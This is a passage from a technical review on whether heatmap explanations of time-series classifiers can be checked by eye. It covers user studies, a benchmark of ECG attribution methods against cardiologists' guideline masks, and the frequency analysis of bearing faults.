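Some ways round the limit keep the single score. *timeXplain* (Mujkanovic, Doskoč and colleagues, 2020) extends SHAP to score a signal's frequency content or summary statistics as well as stretches of time. A score for a frequency is still one number, but it describes a repetition, which no individual reading can represent. The 2026 preprint instead proposes a table with an entry for every pair of variables at every time lag. It leaves open how to fill in the table correctly, and it concedes that people could not read the result directly, which would make the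 explanation harder to check by eye.

### Evidence that is everywhere or looks like nothing

Some evidence is spread across the whole recording. A worn motor may run slightly rougher throughout, or a sensor may drift so slowly that no part of the plot looks odd. A faithful saliency map then tints the whole window faintly, as with the network that had learned an electrical hum. To a viewer, this looks as if the method found nothing.

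When evidence is spread across a signal, engineers often use a Fourier transform to convert the signal into its frequencies. *Visual Explanations with Attributions and Counterfactuals on Time Series Classification* (2023), which draws on interviews with domain experts, describes this as the most common way to make such data readable, though it notes that even the transformed data can take time to interpret. The conversion gives an expert something to look for, but it does not help someone who does not know which frequencies a healthy machine produces.

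In other recordings, the evidence is a stretch where nothing happens. Schlegel and colleagues note that a zero can indicate an anomaly. A stopped pump or a paused heart would be examples. Viewers tend to look at the tall parts of a curve, so a heatmap that colours a flat stretch looks wrong even when the model used that stretch.

Jeyakumar and colleagues found that heatmaps for electrocardiograms sometimes marked flat sections instead of the heartbeat's spikes, and that heatmaps for speech sometimes marked stretches without any speech. They compare this to explaining "airplane" by colouring the sky, and they suspect that such mismatches made people like heatmaps less. The mismatch is easier to investigate in an image, however. A viewer who sees colour on the sky can immediately suspect that the network recognises planes by their background, and can test this by pasting the plane onto a different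 background. Colour on a flat section of a heartbeat could mean that the network measures the pause, that it has learned a quirk of the recording device, or that the attribution method is faulty. Someone without training in electrocardiograms would have trouble even listing these possibilities.

### More readings than a plot can show

A photograph fills two dimensions of the screen, and its colour map can be laid directly over it. A signal's readings are packed along one dimension, leaving most of the plot empty. On a plot 1,000 pixels wide, 3,000 readings fall three to a pixel column. If one of the three has a high score and the others have low ones, the colour displayed depends on how the software draws them. A ten-second electrocardiogram with 12 leads and 500 readings a second has 60,000 readings, each with its own score.

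Schlegel and Keim reviewed the designs researchers have tried, and each has a drawback. One replaces the line with coloured circles, which overlap so that later readings hide earlier ones. Another colours the line itself, but on some colour scales parts of the line become hard to see. A third shows only a strip of coloured scores, which is easy to scan for patterns but doesn't show what the signal was doing at those moments. Schlegel's own group put the colours behind the line, which keeps both the signal and the scores but, according to the review, is harder to read. Plotting the scores separately avoids the clutter, but the viewer has to match positions between two plots.

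Schlegel and Keim observe that a high score often sits right next to a low one, which can be puzzling because people expect a network to have learned a pattern rather than individual readings. On a photograph, viewers tend to blend such speckles into a region because they can see from the object's outline where the region should end. A signal has no such outline, so a viewer who wants to smooth the scores must decide how much to smooth them. The right amount depends on the length of the relevant pattern, which the map was supposed to reveal.

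Multiple channels make a map harder to check, because the viewer has to judge both when something important happened and in which channel. According to Ismail and colleagues, maps often highlight the right moment but colour nearly every channel there. A layperson looking at 12 curves, all red at the same place, can hardly know that only two of them should be.

### An experiment without prior expectations

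In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied what people can do with a heatmap when they have no expectations about the signal. The researchers generated each signal as a random walk of 200 readings, a line that wanders up and down by chance. They then added one peak (class A) or one valley (class B), 30 readings long, at a random place in each signal. The random walk also produced peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants could not easily find the added one without help.

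The researchers told participants that an AI had classified each signal, but there was no classifier. The planted feature alone determined the class, so the researchers knew exactly where a correct heatmap should be. They added noise to the highlighting and smoothed it to make it look realistic, and they moved it sideways for some participants. The highlighting overlapped the planted feature by 100, 85, 70 or 55%, and each participant saw only one of these levels.

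The 200 participants lived in the UK or the US and had at least a bachelor's degree, and about a third reported a technical background. Each participant first predicted the AI's decision for 20 signals, learning the actual decision after each one, and then predicted 20 more without feedback. Predicting a model's decision after seeing its explanation is called forward simulation. Even a perfect heatmap did not reveal the decision, because it showed where the relevant feature was but not whether it was a peak or a valley. Guessing would give an accuracy of .50.

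| Overlap with the planted feature | Participants | Mean accuracy | Named the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | 2 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than with correct heatmaps. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive because the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of .148 to a gain of .017. Accuracy at 70% had little room to fall further, and the researchers could rule out an additional drop of .10 or more at 55%.

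The displacements that produced these numbers are small. At 70% overlap, the highlighted stretch was nine readings away from its proper place, less than 5% of the plot's width. A coloured patch moved that far on a photograph of a dog would usually still lie on the dog, and most viewers would ignore the difference because they know what a dog looks like and can correct for the error without trying. On the random walk, participants could not tell that the patch was slightly off, because the neighbouring bumps looked just as relevant as the planted one.

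The averages also hide a split between participants. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants correctly predicted at least 16 of the 20 decisions, while many of the others stayed near chance. When the heatmaps were 70% or 55% correct, nobody predicted more than 15. Less accurate heatmaps mostly reduced the number of people who worked out how to use them, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

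Afterwards, participants described the pattern they thought the AI had used. Of the 51 participants who saw fully correct maps, 14 named local peaks and valleys, and 31 named something else, such as the overall trend. Of the 23 good predictors in this group, 12 gave the right rule, nine gave a wrong one and two gave none. Because the task was so abstract, some of them may have learned to respond to a shape they could not put into words. Across all four groups, 23 participants described only the colours, not the curve. One wrote that the AI "focused on the hot areas", which only restates what a heatmap shows.

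Participants' confidence was a poor guide to how much they had understood. In the group with correct maps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 70% and 55% overlap, 40% and 37% still agreed, although their predictions were barely better than guesses. Ratings correlated somewhat with accuracy when the maps were fully correct (.28 to .43), and hardly at all otherwise. Visual review relies on a similar feeling that a map makes sense, and participants in this experiment often kept that feeling when the maps were no longer useful.

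Baer and colleagues chose random walks because nobody has expectations about them. Their experiment therefore shows what happens when people have no expectations, but not how often that is the case with real signals. Most participants were laypeople, the rule was much simpler than anything a real network learns, and real attribution methods make errors other than shifting a patch sideways. Participants also predicted decisions rather than judging whether the heatmaps were correct, so the study tests visual review only indirectly.

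Every group saw a heatmap, so it is unclear whether the poor ones misled people or just didn't help them. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), a study of image explanations, handled this better by including one group without explanations and another that saw a saliency map unrelated to the classifier.

The experiment also had no image condition, so we can't assume that participants would have done well with photographs. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, gave people LRP heatmaps for an image classifier. The maps helped them learn about some specific features the network responded to, but helped them very little in predicting its output for new images.

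### Preferences, free exploration and simpler curves

The study by Jeyakumar and colleagues comes closest to a direct comparison because it used the same kind of question for images and for a sensor signal. Participants saw two explanations side by side and picked the better one. The figures show how often they chose each method's explanation when it was shown.

| Explanation | Photographs | Speech | Heartbeats |
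|---|---|---|---|
| Similar training examples | 89.6% | 70.9% | 84.8% |
| Grad-CAM++ heatmap | 50.8% | 48.1% | 42.0% |
| Plain saliency map | 39.4% | 46.1% | 40.4% |
| SHAP | 33.7% | 34.7% | 32.8% |

The lower score of Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, on heartbeats may not mean that heatmaps work less well there, because harder comparisons alone could account for much of the gap. For photographs, the study also included LIME and Anchor, a method that explains a prediction with an if-then rule, so only about one in five of each heatmap's comparisons was against the winning method, versus one in three for heartbeats. The other two heatmap methods scored about the same on both kinds of data.

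The study also measured only what people liked. Participants never had to spot a wrong heatmap, so equal popularity would not show that they could check heatmaps equally well. A more direct test would show the same people correct and deliberately wrong heatmaps for both photographs and sensor signals. None of these user studies did that, so the claim that visual review is weaker for time series still rests mainly on reasoning about what viewers know.

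The preference for similar examples suggests that people find it easier to compare one heartbeat with another than to interpret colours on a single one. They can see that two heartbeats have the same shape without knowing what either one means. Håvardstun, Ferri and colleagues (2024) built a tool around this idea. It shows typical signals for each class, along with altered signals that the classifier would label differently. Users can also create their own signals and see how the classifier labels them, to test their guesses about its rule.

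Novices did not benefit from this, although in principle it is a much better way to learn about a classifier than looking at a heatmap. In *Evaluating Simplification Algorithms for Interpretability of Time Series Classification*, Marti-Perez, Håvardstun and colleagues (2025) recall that non-expert users in the tool's evaluation could not use the freedom to explore. They take this as support for the view that time series are particularly unintuitive. The tool may also have been at fault, but there is a simpler reason to expect the result, which is that users need a guess before they can test it. Anyone can wonder whether a dog classifier relies on the grass in a photo, but a person who sees only a wiggly line may not know what to change.

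Marti-Perez and colleagues therefore tried to simplify the curves. They kept some of a signal's readings, joined them with straight lines and checked whether the classifier still gave the same label. Across 28 public datasets, the best of their four algorithms needed an average of 22% of the readings to preserve the label in 95% of cases. On four datasets with regularly repeating patterns, 5% or less was enough. A curve made of six or seven straight pieces has parts people can describe, such as "a steep rise, then a plateau".

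They did not test whether this helps people, but they did test a language model, GPT-4.1. It received a few simplified examples of each class and had to predict how the classifier would label others. It typically did best with a moderate level of detail and got worse when it received the full curves. That is encouraging, but people may be overloaded by different things than a language model is. Simplified curves can also mislead someone checking a classifier, because the classifier may give the same label based on different evidence. For example, a network that relied on faint high-frequency noise in the original curve must use something else once simplification has removed that noise.

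### Signals that trained readers know

Some people do have expectations about some signals. Schlegel and colleagues (2019) describe raw time series as hardly interpretable even for experts, but they also allow that an expert with domain knowledge can verify a heatmap by inspecting it. Both claims can be true because they apply to different signals.

A cardiologist reading an electrocardiogram can name the waves, knows their order, and knows what heart activity each one corresponds to. Recordings of gait, the way a person walks, are similar. A motion sensor on the foot records a pattern that repeats with every stride, with a sharp jolt when the heel lands and a smoother stretch while the leg swings forward. Someone who works with such recordings can tell that the heel landed late and can form an opinion about a heatmap that colours the landing. Like a layperson looking at a photograph, these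 readers can name the parts and have some idea of which ones should matter. Repetition also helps, because they can question a map that colours the landing in one stride but not in the next.

Knowledge of one kind of signal does not carry over to others. Löffler and colleagues stress how diverse time series are, and their case study concerns recordings of people using tools. A cardiologist's experience with electrocardiograms would not help with those recordings, whereas anyone who can recognise a dog in a photograph can also recognise a bicycle. Even in a familiar signal, experts know only the features they look at. A network may pick up a tiny difference in the shape of a wave that no textbook mentions, and an expert can then judge no better than a layperson whether the map should highlight it.

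Baer and colleagues leave open whether expertise would compensate for an inaccurate heatmap or make its effects worse. A cardiologist might notice that a highlighted patch is slightly misplaced and mentally move it to the nearest wave, as a layperson would with a patch beside a dog. But a cardiologist who expects the evidence to lie on the tall central spike may also accept a map that highlights the spike only because it is tall.

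## Electrocardiograms: checking heatmaps against diagnostic guidelines

Checking heatmaps by eye should work better on electrocardiograms than on other sensor signals. For many conditions, published guidelines specify which part of the heartbeat to examine, so cardiologists can say where a heatmap should highlight the signal before they look at it. Researchers can also score each attribution method by how far its heatmaps depart from that expectation.

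### What cardiologists look for in a heartbeat

An electrocardiogram records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. A standard recording has 12 leads, which capture the same heartbeat from different directions. Six of them, V1 to V6, come from electrodes on the chest, and the other six are the limb leads.

A normal beat starts with the P wave, a small bump that appears as the heart's upper chambers activate. The QRS complex follows, a sharp spike from the larger lower chambers. Its highest point is the R-peak, and the dip just after it is the S wave. The ST segment comes next and is normally almost flat. The T wave follows it, a broader bump that appears as the lower chambers recover. The PR interval runs from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex. Between waves, the trace stays close to the isoelectric line, the level that marks no electrical activity.

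Gumpfer and colleagues built their study around four conditions:

| Condition | What is wrong | Main signs in the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Atrioventricular block | The signal from the upper to the lower chambers is late or missing | PR interval longer than 200 milliseconds |
| Ischemia | The heart muscle gets too little blood | ST segment above or below the isoelectric line in related leads, most often among V1–V6 |
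| Right bundle branch block | The signal is late in the right branch of the heart's wiring | QRS complex longer than 120 milliseconds, M-shaped in V1–V2, with a broad S wave in V5–V6 |
| Left bundle branch block | The signal is late in the left branch | QRS complex longer than 120 milliseconds, with a deep S wave in V1–V2 and a broad, notched peak in V5–V6 |

The evidence for the first two conditions lies in low stretches of the curve, while the evidence for the bundle branch blocks lies in the tallest part. The researchers chose the conditions for this contrast. A method that highlights any tall part of the curve can do well on the bundle branch blocks without reflecting anything the network has learned, but it should do badly on ischemia.

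### Why a single beat can mislead

Papers on heart recordings often print a few heatmaps and note that they highlight a medically relevant part of the signal. *Deep learning model for diagnosing lupus erythematosus in cardiac patients* (2025), for example, reports that Grad-CAM consistently highlighted the QRS complex in patients with lupus, and cites studies that link the disease to changes there. But the QRS complex is the most prominent part of the beat, and many heart problems alter it. The maps would look just as plausible if Grad-CAM favoured the QRS complex regardless of what the network had learned.

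Formal checks are uncommon. *MM-GradCAM* (2026) describes the clinical significance of its maps as verified after a cardiologist evaluated them. *ECG-XPLAIM* (2025) cites a review of explainable AI in cardiology, which found that 43% of studies did not assess the quality of their explanations and only 11% involved clinicians in the assessment.

Even a careful reader can't tell from a single map whether its pattern comes from the recording, the network or the attribution method. Jones, Deligianni and Dalton (2022), in *Improving ECG Classification Interpretability using Saliency Maps*, argued that reviewing recordings one by one makes systematic biases hard to find. They divided each heartbeat into blocks of a tenth of a second and compared typical saliency values across whole classes of beats. They had good reason to look for biases, because their networks' precision and recall fell by 40–60%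 on patients who were not in the training data.

Averaging can also make saliency maps look closer to the textbook pattern than the single map a doctor would see. Riek, Akcakaya and colleagues (2024), in *ECG-SMART-NET*, trained a network to detect heart attacks caused by a completely blocked artery. Averaged over 83 such cases, its saliency maps scored the ST segment and T wave highest in most leads, roughly where a cardiologist would look. The individual maps were more localised, and the important leads differed between recordings. An average is therefore better suited to checking a method or a network than one patient's explanation.

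### Thirteen methods scored against the guidelines

In July 2026, Gumpfer and colleagues published the most thorough comparison of this kind. They used PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,799 ten-second, 12-lead recordings, and trained a separate convolutional network for each condition. The networks scored between 0.93 and 0.99 on the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation.

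They applied 13 gradient-based methods to recordings in which a network had correctly identified the condition it was trained to detect. They took two heartbeats from each recording and stretched or compressed both to 500 time steps, so that each step corresponded to roughly the same part of every beat. They kept only positive scores, which count in favour of the diagnosis, scaled them to between 0 and 1, and discarded those below 0.05.

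Two board-certified cardiologists then specified the reference masks, regions marked in advance as the place where the evidence should lie. The mask is the PR interval for atrioventricular block, the ST segment for ischemia and the QRS complex for both bundle branch blocks. A method's coverage is the percentage of its total positive score that falls inside the mask:

$$\mathrm{Cov} = 100 \cdot \frac{\sum_{b,l,t} M_t\, R^+_{b,l,t}}{\sum_{b,l,t} R^+_{b,l,t}}$$

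Here $R^+_{b,l,t}$ is the positive score for beat $b$, lead $l$ and time step $t$, and $M_t$ is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside it. A wide mask catches more colour by luck than a narrow one, so the researchers also scored maps made of random numbers and measured how much better each method did:

$$\mathrm{NCov} = 100 \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Cov} - \mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{rand}}}{100 - \mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{rand}}}$$

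On this normalised scale, 0% is chance and 100% means that all the colour lies inside the mask.

For ischemia, random maps had 38.1% of their score in the ST segment. The best method had 63.8% there, which gives $(63.8 - 38.1)/(100 - 38.1) = 25.7/61.9$, or about +41.5%. LRP-ε had only 4.6% there, which gives $-33.5/61.9$, or about −54%. This is close to the worst possible result of −62%, which a map would get if none of its score were in the ST segment.

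The table shows seven of the methods and a map that copies the signal's values. The second column gives the average rank correlation between the curve's height, ignoring its sign, and the size of the score. The other columns give normalised coverage in per cent.

| Method | Correlation with height | Atrioventricular block | Ischemia | Right bundle | Left bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-ε with SIGN | 0.16 | 56.7 | 41.5 | 80.9 | 63.7 |
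| Gradient × SIGN | 0.08 | 47.7 | 22.8 | 60.4 | 50.5 |
| Gradient × input | 0.57 | 34.7 | 15.5 | 85.4 | 79.0 |
| Plain gradient | 0.07 | 45.4 | −8.6 | 53.1 | 55.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69 | −9.0 | −14.6 | 94.4 | 71.5 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.32 | 36.9 | −37.7 | 86.9 | 90.6 |
| LRP-ε | 0.67 | 24.9 | −54.0 | 95.6 | 91.0 |
| Copy of the signal | 1.00 | −33.1 | −4.8 | 42.3 | 21.5 |

Nine of the 13 methods fell below chance on at least one condition, meaning random numbers would have matched the guideline better. Eight of the nine did so on ischemia, so this result depends heavily on one condition and on the one network trained to detect it. Some of the shortfalls were also small; SmoothGrad, for instance, fell only to −2.9%.

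The researchers ranked each method by the condition on which it performed worst, because a hospital would choose one method and use it whatever condition a patient had. The three methods with SIGN in their name took the top three places. By average score, LRP-ε with SIGN still comes first, at 60.7%, but SmoothGrad × SIGN drops to 11th of 13. Gumpfer and colleagues disclose that they proposed the SIGN methods in earlier work. They released their code, so others can rerun the comparison.

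### Why a glowing R-peak looks convincing

Integrated gradients had the highest average correlation with the height of the curve, at 0.69, followed by LRP-ε at 0.67. As Gumpfer and colleagues acknowledge, this is partly because these methods multiply by the input or by its distance from a baseline. A high correlation would not matter much if the network relied on the tall parts of the curve. The ischemia results are a bigger problem, because the heatmaps highlighted the R-peaks and T waves on either side of the segment that cardiologists examine.

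A cardiologist who checked LRP-ε on right bundle branch block would see nothing wrong, because the method placed 97.0% of its positive score on the QRS complex, where cardiologists should look according to the guideline. But the copy of the signal, which doesn't use the network, just as the edge detector didn't for photographs, placed 60.7% there, compared with 31.9% for random numbers. The cardiologist's approval on bundle branch blocks is therefore little reason to trust the method on ischemia, where the same cardiologist would probably object.

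Bundle branch blocks are diagnosed from the width and shape of the QRS complex, but the methods that follow signal height concentrate their colour on a single point, usually the R-peak. The SIGN methods spread it along the complex. Spreading the colour does not raise the coverage score, because the mask spans the whole complex and a single bright point inside it can get the full score.

SIGN replaces the value of each reading with its sign, +1 or −1, before multiplying it by the gradient. In the earlier example with four time points, gradient × input gave scores of 0.2, 1.5, 0.3 and 0.4, so the tall peak ranked highest. Gradient × SIGN gives 2.0, 0.3, 1.5 and 1.0, so the peak ranks lowest.

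These are the sizes of the plain gradient, and only the signs can differ, so the two methods have almost identical correlations with height. Yet their coverage on ischemia differs, at 52.2% for gradient × SIGN and 32.8% for the plain gradient, because the evaluation counts only positive scores. Suppose the ST segment has dropped below the isoelectric line, and a further drop would raise the network's output for ischemia. The gradient there is negative, so the evaluation discards it. Multiplying by the reading's negative sign makes the score positive, so it counts. If the evaluation had used the size of each score regardless of sign, the two methods would have had the same coverage.

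Amplitude alone also doesn't explain which methods did worst. Gradient × input gives scores with the same signs as gradient × SIGN but tracks amplitude closely, and 47.7% of its score still fell in the ST segment. Gumpfer and colleagues suggest that it did better than integrated gradients and DeepSHAP because it subtracts no baseline. But SmoothGrad × input subtracts no baseline either, and its normalised coverage on ischemia was −33.4%.

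The very low result for LRP-ε may depend on a setting. LRP-ε is equivalent to gradient × input in ReLU networks only if the stabilising constant is negligible, but Gumpfer and colleagues set it to half a standard deviation of the signal. That may account for much of the gap between 4.6% and 47.7%. The amplitude bias is real, but how badly a method fails also depends on details that a heatmap doesn't show.

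### What follows when two maps of one network disagree

Since all 13 methods explained the same network on the same recordings, the gap between 63.8% and 4.6% on the ST segment must come from the methods. Gumpfer and colleagues conclude that methods which disagree this much can't all reflect how the network works equally well. A doctor who sees only one map can't notice this disagreement.

It is harder to say which map is better. The masks mark what a cardiologist would use, so they test plausibility. If the ischemia network had learned to rely on the height of the R-peak, LRP-ε could be the most faithful method and still rank last. The researchers note that the networks are accurate, and that an earlier study of the same architecture found relevance mostly in the leads that guidelines recommend. High accuracy makes it more likely that a network uses real medical signs, but does not show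 which ones. The earlier study also relied on attribution methods, so it cannot independently confirm their results.

Two maps can also disagree without either being wrong, because some methods measure sensitivity and others measure contribution. Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) found this division in *Signal or noise?*, which compared 12 methods on 90 electrocardiogram networks. Gradient × input did not correlate with the plain gradient or SmoothGrad, but it correlated moderately with integrated gradients and its relatives. Two of those relatives, GradientSHAP and a smoothed version of integrated gradients, reached a correlation of 0.96. Their agreement is not independent confirmation, because the two methods perform nearly the same calculation.

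Gumpfer and colleagues left out tests that alter the signal, since a distorted heartbeat may change a network's output simply because it is unrealistic. Their results therefore cannot establish how faithful any of the methods is. They also concede that the masks are crude. A mask records when something happens in a beat but not in which lead, so colour in an irrelevant lead scores as well as colour in a relevant one. The masks for the two bundle branch blocks are identical, although the blocks look different and cardiologists easily tell them apart. In atrioventricular block, the decisive sign is the length of the PR interval, and colour inside the interval does not show that the network measured that length.

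Random scores should fall inside a mask in proportion to its width, so the chance levels suggest that the PR, ST and QRS masks cover about 34%, 38% and 32% of the beat. These add up to 104%, even though the three segments follow one another and none of them includes the T wave. The masks must therefore overlap, and some of the colour credited to one segment may belong to its neighbour.

The researchers tested how much the edges of the masks matter. When they widened or narrowed the masks by 10 of the 500 time steps at each edge, the main ranking held. When they widened the masks by 20 steps, several methods that follow height rose above chance because the ST mask included part of the QRS complex. LRP-ε with SIGN ranked first throughout.

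### Asking a network for the height of one wave

Wagner, Mehari and colleagues (2024) had earlier relied less on assumptions about what a network uses. In *Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis*, they trained networks to predict the height of a particular wave in each lead. A network that predicts the height of the P wave in lead V1 presumably uses the P wave in that lead.

They tested four methods in six experiments, one for each combination of two network architectures and three waves (P, R and T). Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and LRP gave the most relevance to the area around the R-peak even when the network was predicting the height of a P or T wave. This is why Grad-CAM's focus on the QRS complex in lupus patients is such weak evidence about lupus. According to the paper's text, only the plain saliency map gave the most relevance to the correct wave in all six experiments. The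 figure caption contradicts this, stating that every method favoured the QRS complex.

The expected answer is not completely certain in this test either. Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that a network might use the R-peak to locate another wave before measuring it. It might also get the height from a different lead, since four of the six limb leads are simple combinations of the other two. Consistent with this, the methods picked out the correct lead more clearly among the chest leads, especially V1 to V3, than among the limb leads.

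After choosing plain saliency, they trained networks to recognise heart conditions and averaged the maps for the 100 strongest predictions of each condition. The averaged maps agreed well with cardiologists' rules. For both networks, they highlighted the R-peaks in V5, V1 and V6 for an enlarged left ventricle, and the start of the QRS complex in V1 and V2 for an old infarction at the front of the heart. But the main signs of all the conditions studied lie in the QRS complex, where even a heatmap that just copies the signal can beat chance. The study did not include a condition such as ischemia, whose main sign is in a flat stretch of the signal.

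Gumpfer and colleagues found that the plain gradient fell below chance. Their result is not strictly comparable with that of Wagner and colleagues, who used the size of the gradient, because Gumpfer and colleagues kept only its positive part. Riek and colleagues also used the size of the gradient, and their averaged maps highlighted the ST segment. Arends and colleagues give another reason for caution, since they found that plain saliency maps still somewhat resembled the originals after the network's weights had been randomised.

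Because a heatmap cannot show whether a network uses the width of the QRS complex, Wagner and colleagues used the concept-testing tool TCAV. They collected recordings with a QRS complex longer than 120 milliseconds and found that both types of network consistently used this feature to predict complete left bundle branch block. TCAV can show directly whether a network uses a duration, but only for features that researchers think to test.

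### Colouring the trace instead of the explanation

Some signs are hard to judge even for someone who knows where to look. The QT interval runs from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave, and a long one can precede a dangerous heart rhythm. Whether it is too long depends on the heart rate. *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations* (Hutchinson, Nkgari and Alahmadi, 2026) shows a prolonged interval of 504 milliseconds at 45 beats a minute next to a normal one of 438 milliseconds at 56 beats a minute. The difference of 66 milliseconds is hard to see on an ordinary trace.

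To make the length of the QT interval visible, the researchers coloured the area under the curve across the interval. The colours become warmer as the interval approaches the risk threshold on the QT nomogram, a chart that takes heart rate into account. The researchers trained two identical image networks on the same heartbeats, one with the colour and one without. The training recordings came from only 22 healthy volunteers who had taken drugs that affect the heart.

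The researchers tested both networks on 873 people with epilepsy from the UK Biobank, a large health database. Seventeen were at risk according to the nomogram. The network with colour scored 0.903 on the ROC measure and found 85 of the 125 at-risk heartbeats, while the one without colour scored 0.719 and found 23. Results were similar at a later visit, mostly with the same people.

Hutchinson and colleagues also compared eight explanation methods on both networks. At the first visit, colour made seven of the eight sets of maps focus more closely on the QT region. Plain saliency gained the most, with its localisation score rising from 0.695 to 0.809. The maps also changed less when the researchers made small changes to the input. A large apparent improvement in faithfulness came largely from the colour network detecting more of the dangerous beats. On the 20 beats that both networks classified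 correctly, that improvement disappeared, and it reversed for three methods, while most of the gains in focus and stability remained.

A map that focuses on the QT interval is easier for a doctor to accept, but this study gives no reason to think it is more faithful. Some of the extra focus was to be expected, because the coloured area nearly coincides with the region used for scoring. The colours also come from the nomogram that determined the correct labels, so they give the network much of the answer. Hutchinson and colleagues propose repeating the experiment with arbitrary colours, which would show whether the medical design matters or any bright filling would work as well.

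The colouring may be more useful to people than to the network. An earlier study that Hutchinson and colleagues cite found that it lets laypeople detect a prolonged QT interval at any heart rate. A viewer who can see the prolonged interval can better judge whether a heatmap highlights the right part of the trace, although their own study did not test this with readers.

### Doctors and heatmaps

Few studies have asked doctors to assess heatmaps of electrocardiograms, and some of those used tasks for which doctors have no known pattern to compare the heatmaps with. In *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis*, Storås, Andersen and colleagues (2023) trained a network to tell a patient's sex from an electrocardiogram, which doctors cannot do. Two practising physicians, neither a cardiologist, examined the network's Grad-CAM maps. For a closer review,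 the researchers selected the 15 maps of normal recordings on which the network was most certain. The physicians first assessed these separately, without knowing the patients' sex, and then reached a consensus.

The physicians could not find any feature of the heartbeat that the maps consistently highlighted. They had expected the maps to highlight the same part of every QRS complex, but this usually did not happen. Most maps for women were almost entirely dark blue, Grad-CAM's colour for low importance, and the physicians guessed that the network classified a recording as female when it detected no male features. By the end, they trusted the network less.

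That loss of trust could have been justified. Storås and colleagues mainly blame the explanation method, noting that other networks had done the same task well on the same dataset. But their own network was right only 74% of the time on new recordings, so the inconsistent maps may have accurately reflected that it had learned no consistent feature. The physicians could not tell which explanation was right. Because they expected repetition, however, they could notice that something was wrong without knowing what the correct evidence would look like.

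Lima, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021), in *Deep neural network-estimated electrocardiographic age as a mortality predictor*, studied a network that estimates a patient's age. Three doctors saw pairs of recordings from people of the same age. The network had overestimated one person's age by more than eight years and underestimated the other's by more than eight years. The doctors had to pick the recording with the higher estimated age. Over 134 pairs, their majority vote was not significantly better than chance. Feedback did not improve their accuracy, which was 64.4% before they received any and 45.5% afterwards.

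The doctors then looked at saliency maps for another 50 pairs, all with normal recordings. Each independently reported that the maps highlighted the P and T waves more than they would have expected. But the researchers did not ask them to guess the ages again using the maps, so the study does not show whether knowing the highlighted locations would have helped.

For a condition that doctors do know, heart attacks caused by blocked arteries, Arends and colleagues cite a usability study in which clinicians gave saliency maps an average rating of 0.66 on a scale from −3 to +3. The review *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly reports that clinicians find such maps "somewhat helpful", mostly as reassurance, and that the maps rarely change how they treat a patient. That reassurance is of doubtful benefit, since a map can look right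 merely because it follows the tallest wave.

A study of explanations in medical terms had a more encouraging result. *An explainable artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiogram analysis model* (2023) describes a model that detects when the heart's main chamber pumps too weakly. The researchers used SHAP to identify the model's criteria and expressed them as combinations of six findings that cardiologists already have names for, such as inverted T waves or a prolonged QT interval. Seven cardiologists read electrocardiograms significantly more accurately after watching a video about these criteria. The study tested whether the explanation taught them something about the disease, not whether they could detect a faulty explanation.

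None of these studies tested whether cardiologists could tell correct heatmaps from deliberately misplaced ones. Gumpfer and colleagues' results suggest that their ability to do so would depend on the diagnosis. A map that colours only the R-peaks should look wrong to a cardiologist checking for ischemia, but the same cardiologist would have little reason to question it when checking for a bundle branch block.

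## Vibration signals: moving the explanation into the frequency spectrum

An engineer looking at the raw vibration of a damaged bearing usually can't point to where the evidence should lie, as a cardiologist can with a heartbeat. But the engineer can calculate how many times a second the damage should make the machine knock, and compare that number with a heatmap that scores frequencies instead of single readings.

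### Nineteen impacts in a quarter-second

A ball bearing has an inner ring that turns with the shaft, an outer ring that normally stays still, and balls that roll between them. A cage keeps the balls evenly spaced. If the outer ring has a crack, each passing ball strikes it and makes the surrounding metal ring like a bell, often at several thousand hertz (cycles per second). The ringing fades before the next ball strikes the crack and starts it again.

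The balls circle the bearing at slightly less than half the speed of the shaft, because they roll between a moving ring and a stationary one. Engineers call the rate at which they pass a point on the outer ring the ball pass frequency, outer ring (BPFO):

$$f_{\mathrm{BPFO}} = \frac{n}{2}\, f_r \left(1 - \frac{d}{D}\cos\alpha\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of balls, $f_r$ the number of shaft rotations per second, $d$ the diameter of a ball, $D$ the diameter of the circle through the balls' centres, and $\alpha$ the contact angle, at which the balls press against the rings. For a bearing with 8 balls, a diameter ratio $d/D$ of 0.24, a contact angle of zero and a shaft that turns 25 times a second, the formula gives $4 \times 25 \times 0.76 = 76$ Hz. This is one impact every 13 milliseconds, or 19 in a quarter-second recording.

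*Optimized Spectral Fault Receptive Fields for Diagnosis-Informed Prognosis* (Muñoz Guitiérrez and Wotawa, 2025) lists similar formulas for the other parts of a bearing. For a defect on the inner ring, the minus sign becomes a plus, which gives 124 Hz in this example.

Noise from the rest of the machine often hides the 19 bursts, so that an engineer cannot count them on the plot and check that a heatmap colours each one. In *CS-SHAP*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) simulated faults with noise as strong as the signal. Although they had designed the faults themselves, they could not say which moments a correct heatmap over time should highlight.

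### Sidebands and the envelope

The impacts make the ringing swell and fade 76 times a second. The simplest model of this multiplies two cosines, a fast one for the ringing at frequency $f_c$ and a slow one for the swelling at frequency $f_m$, where $m$ sets how deep the swelling is:

$$\big[1 + m\cos(2\pi f_m t)\big]\cos(2\pi f_c t) = \cos(2\pi f_c t) + \tfrac{m}{2}\cos\big(2\pi (f_c - f_m)t\big) + \tfrac{m}{2}\cos\big(2\pi (f_c + f_m)t\big)$$

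If the metal rings at 3,000 Hz, the spectrum has a peak there and two smaller ones, called sidebands, at 2,924 and 3,076 Hz. The number the engineer wants, 76 Hz, appears only as the distance between neighboring peaks, not as a peak of its own.

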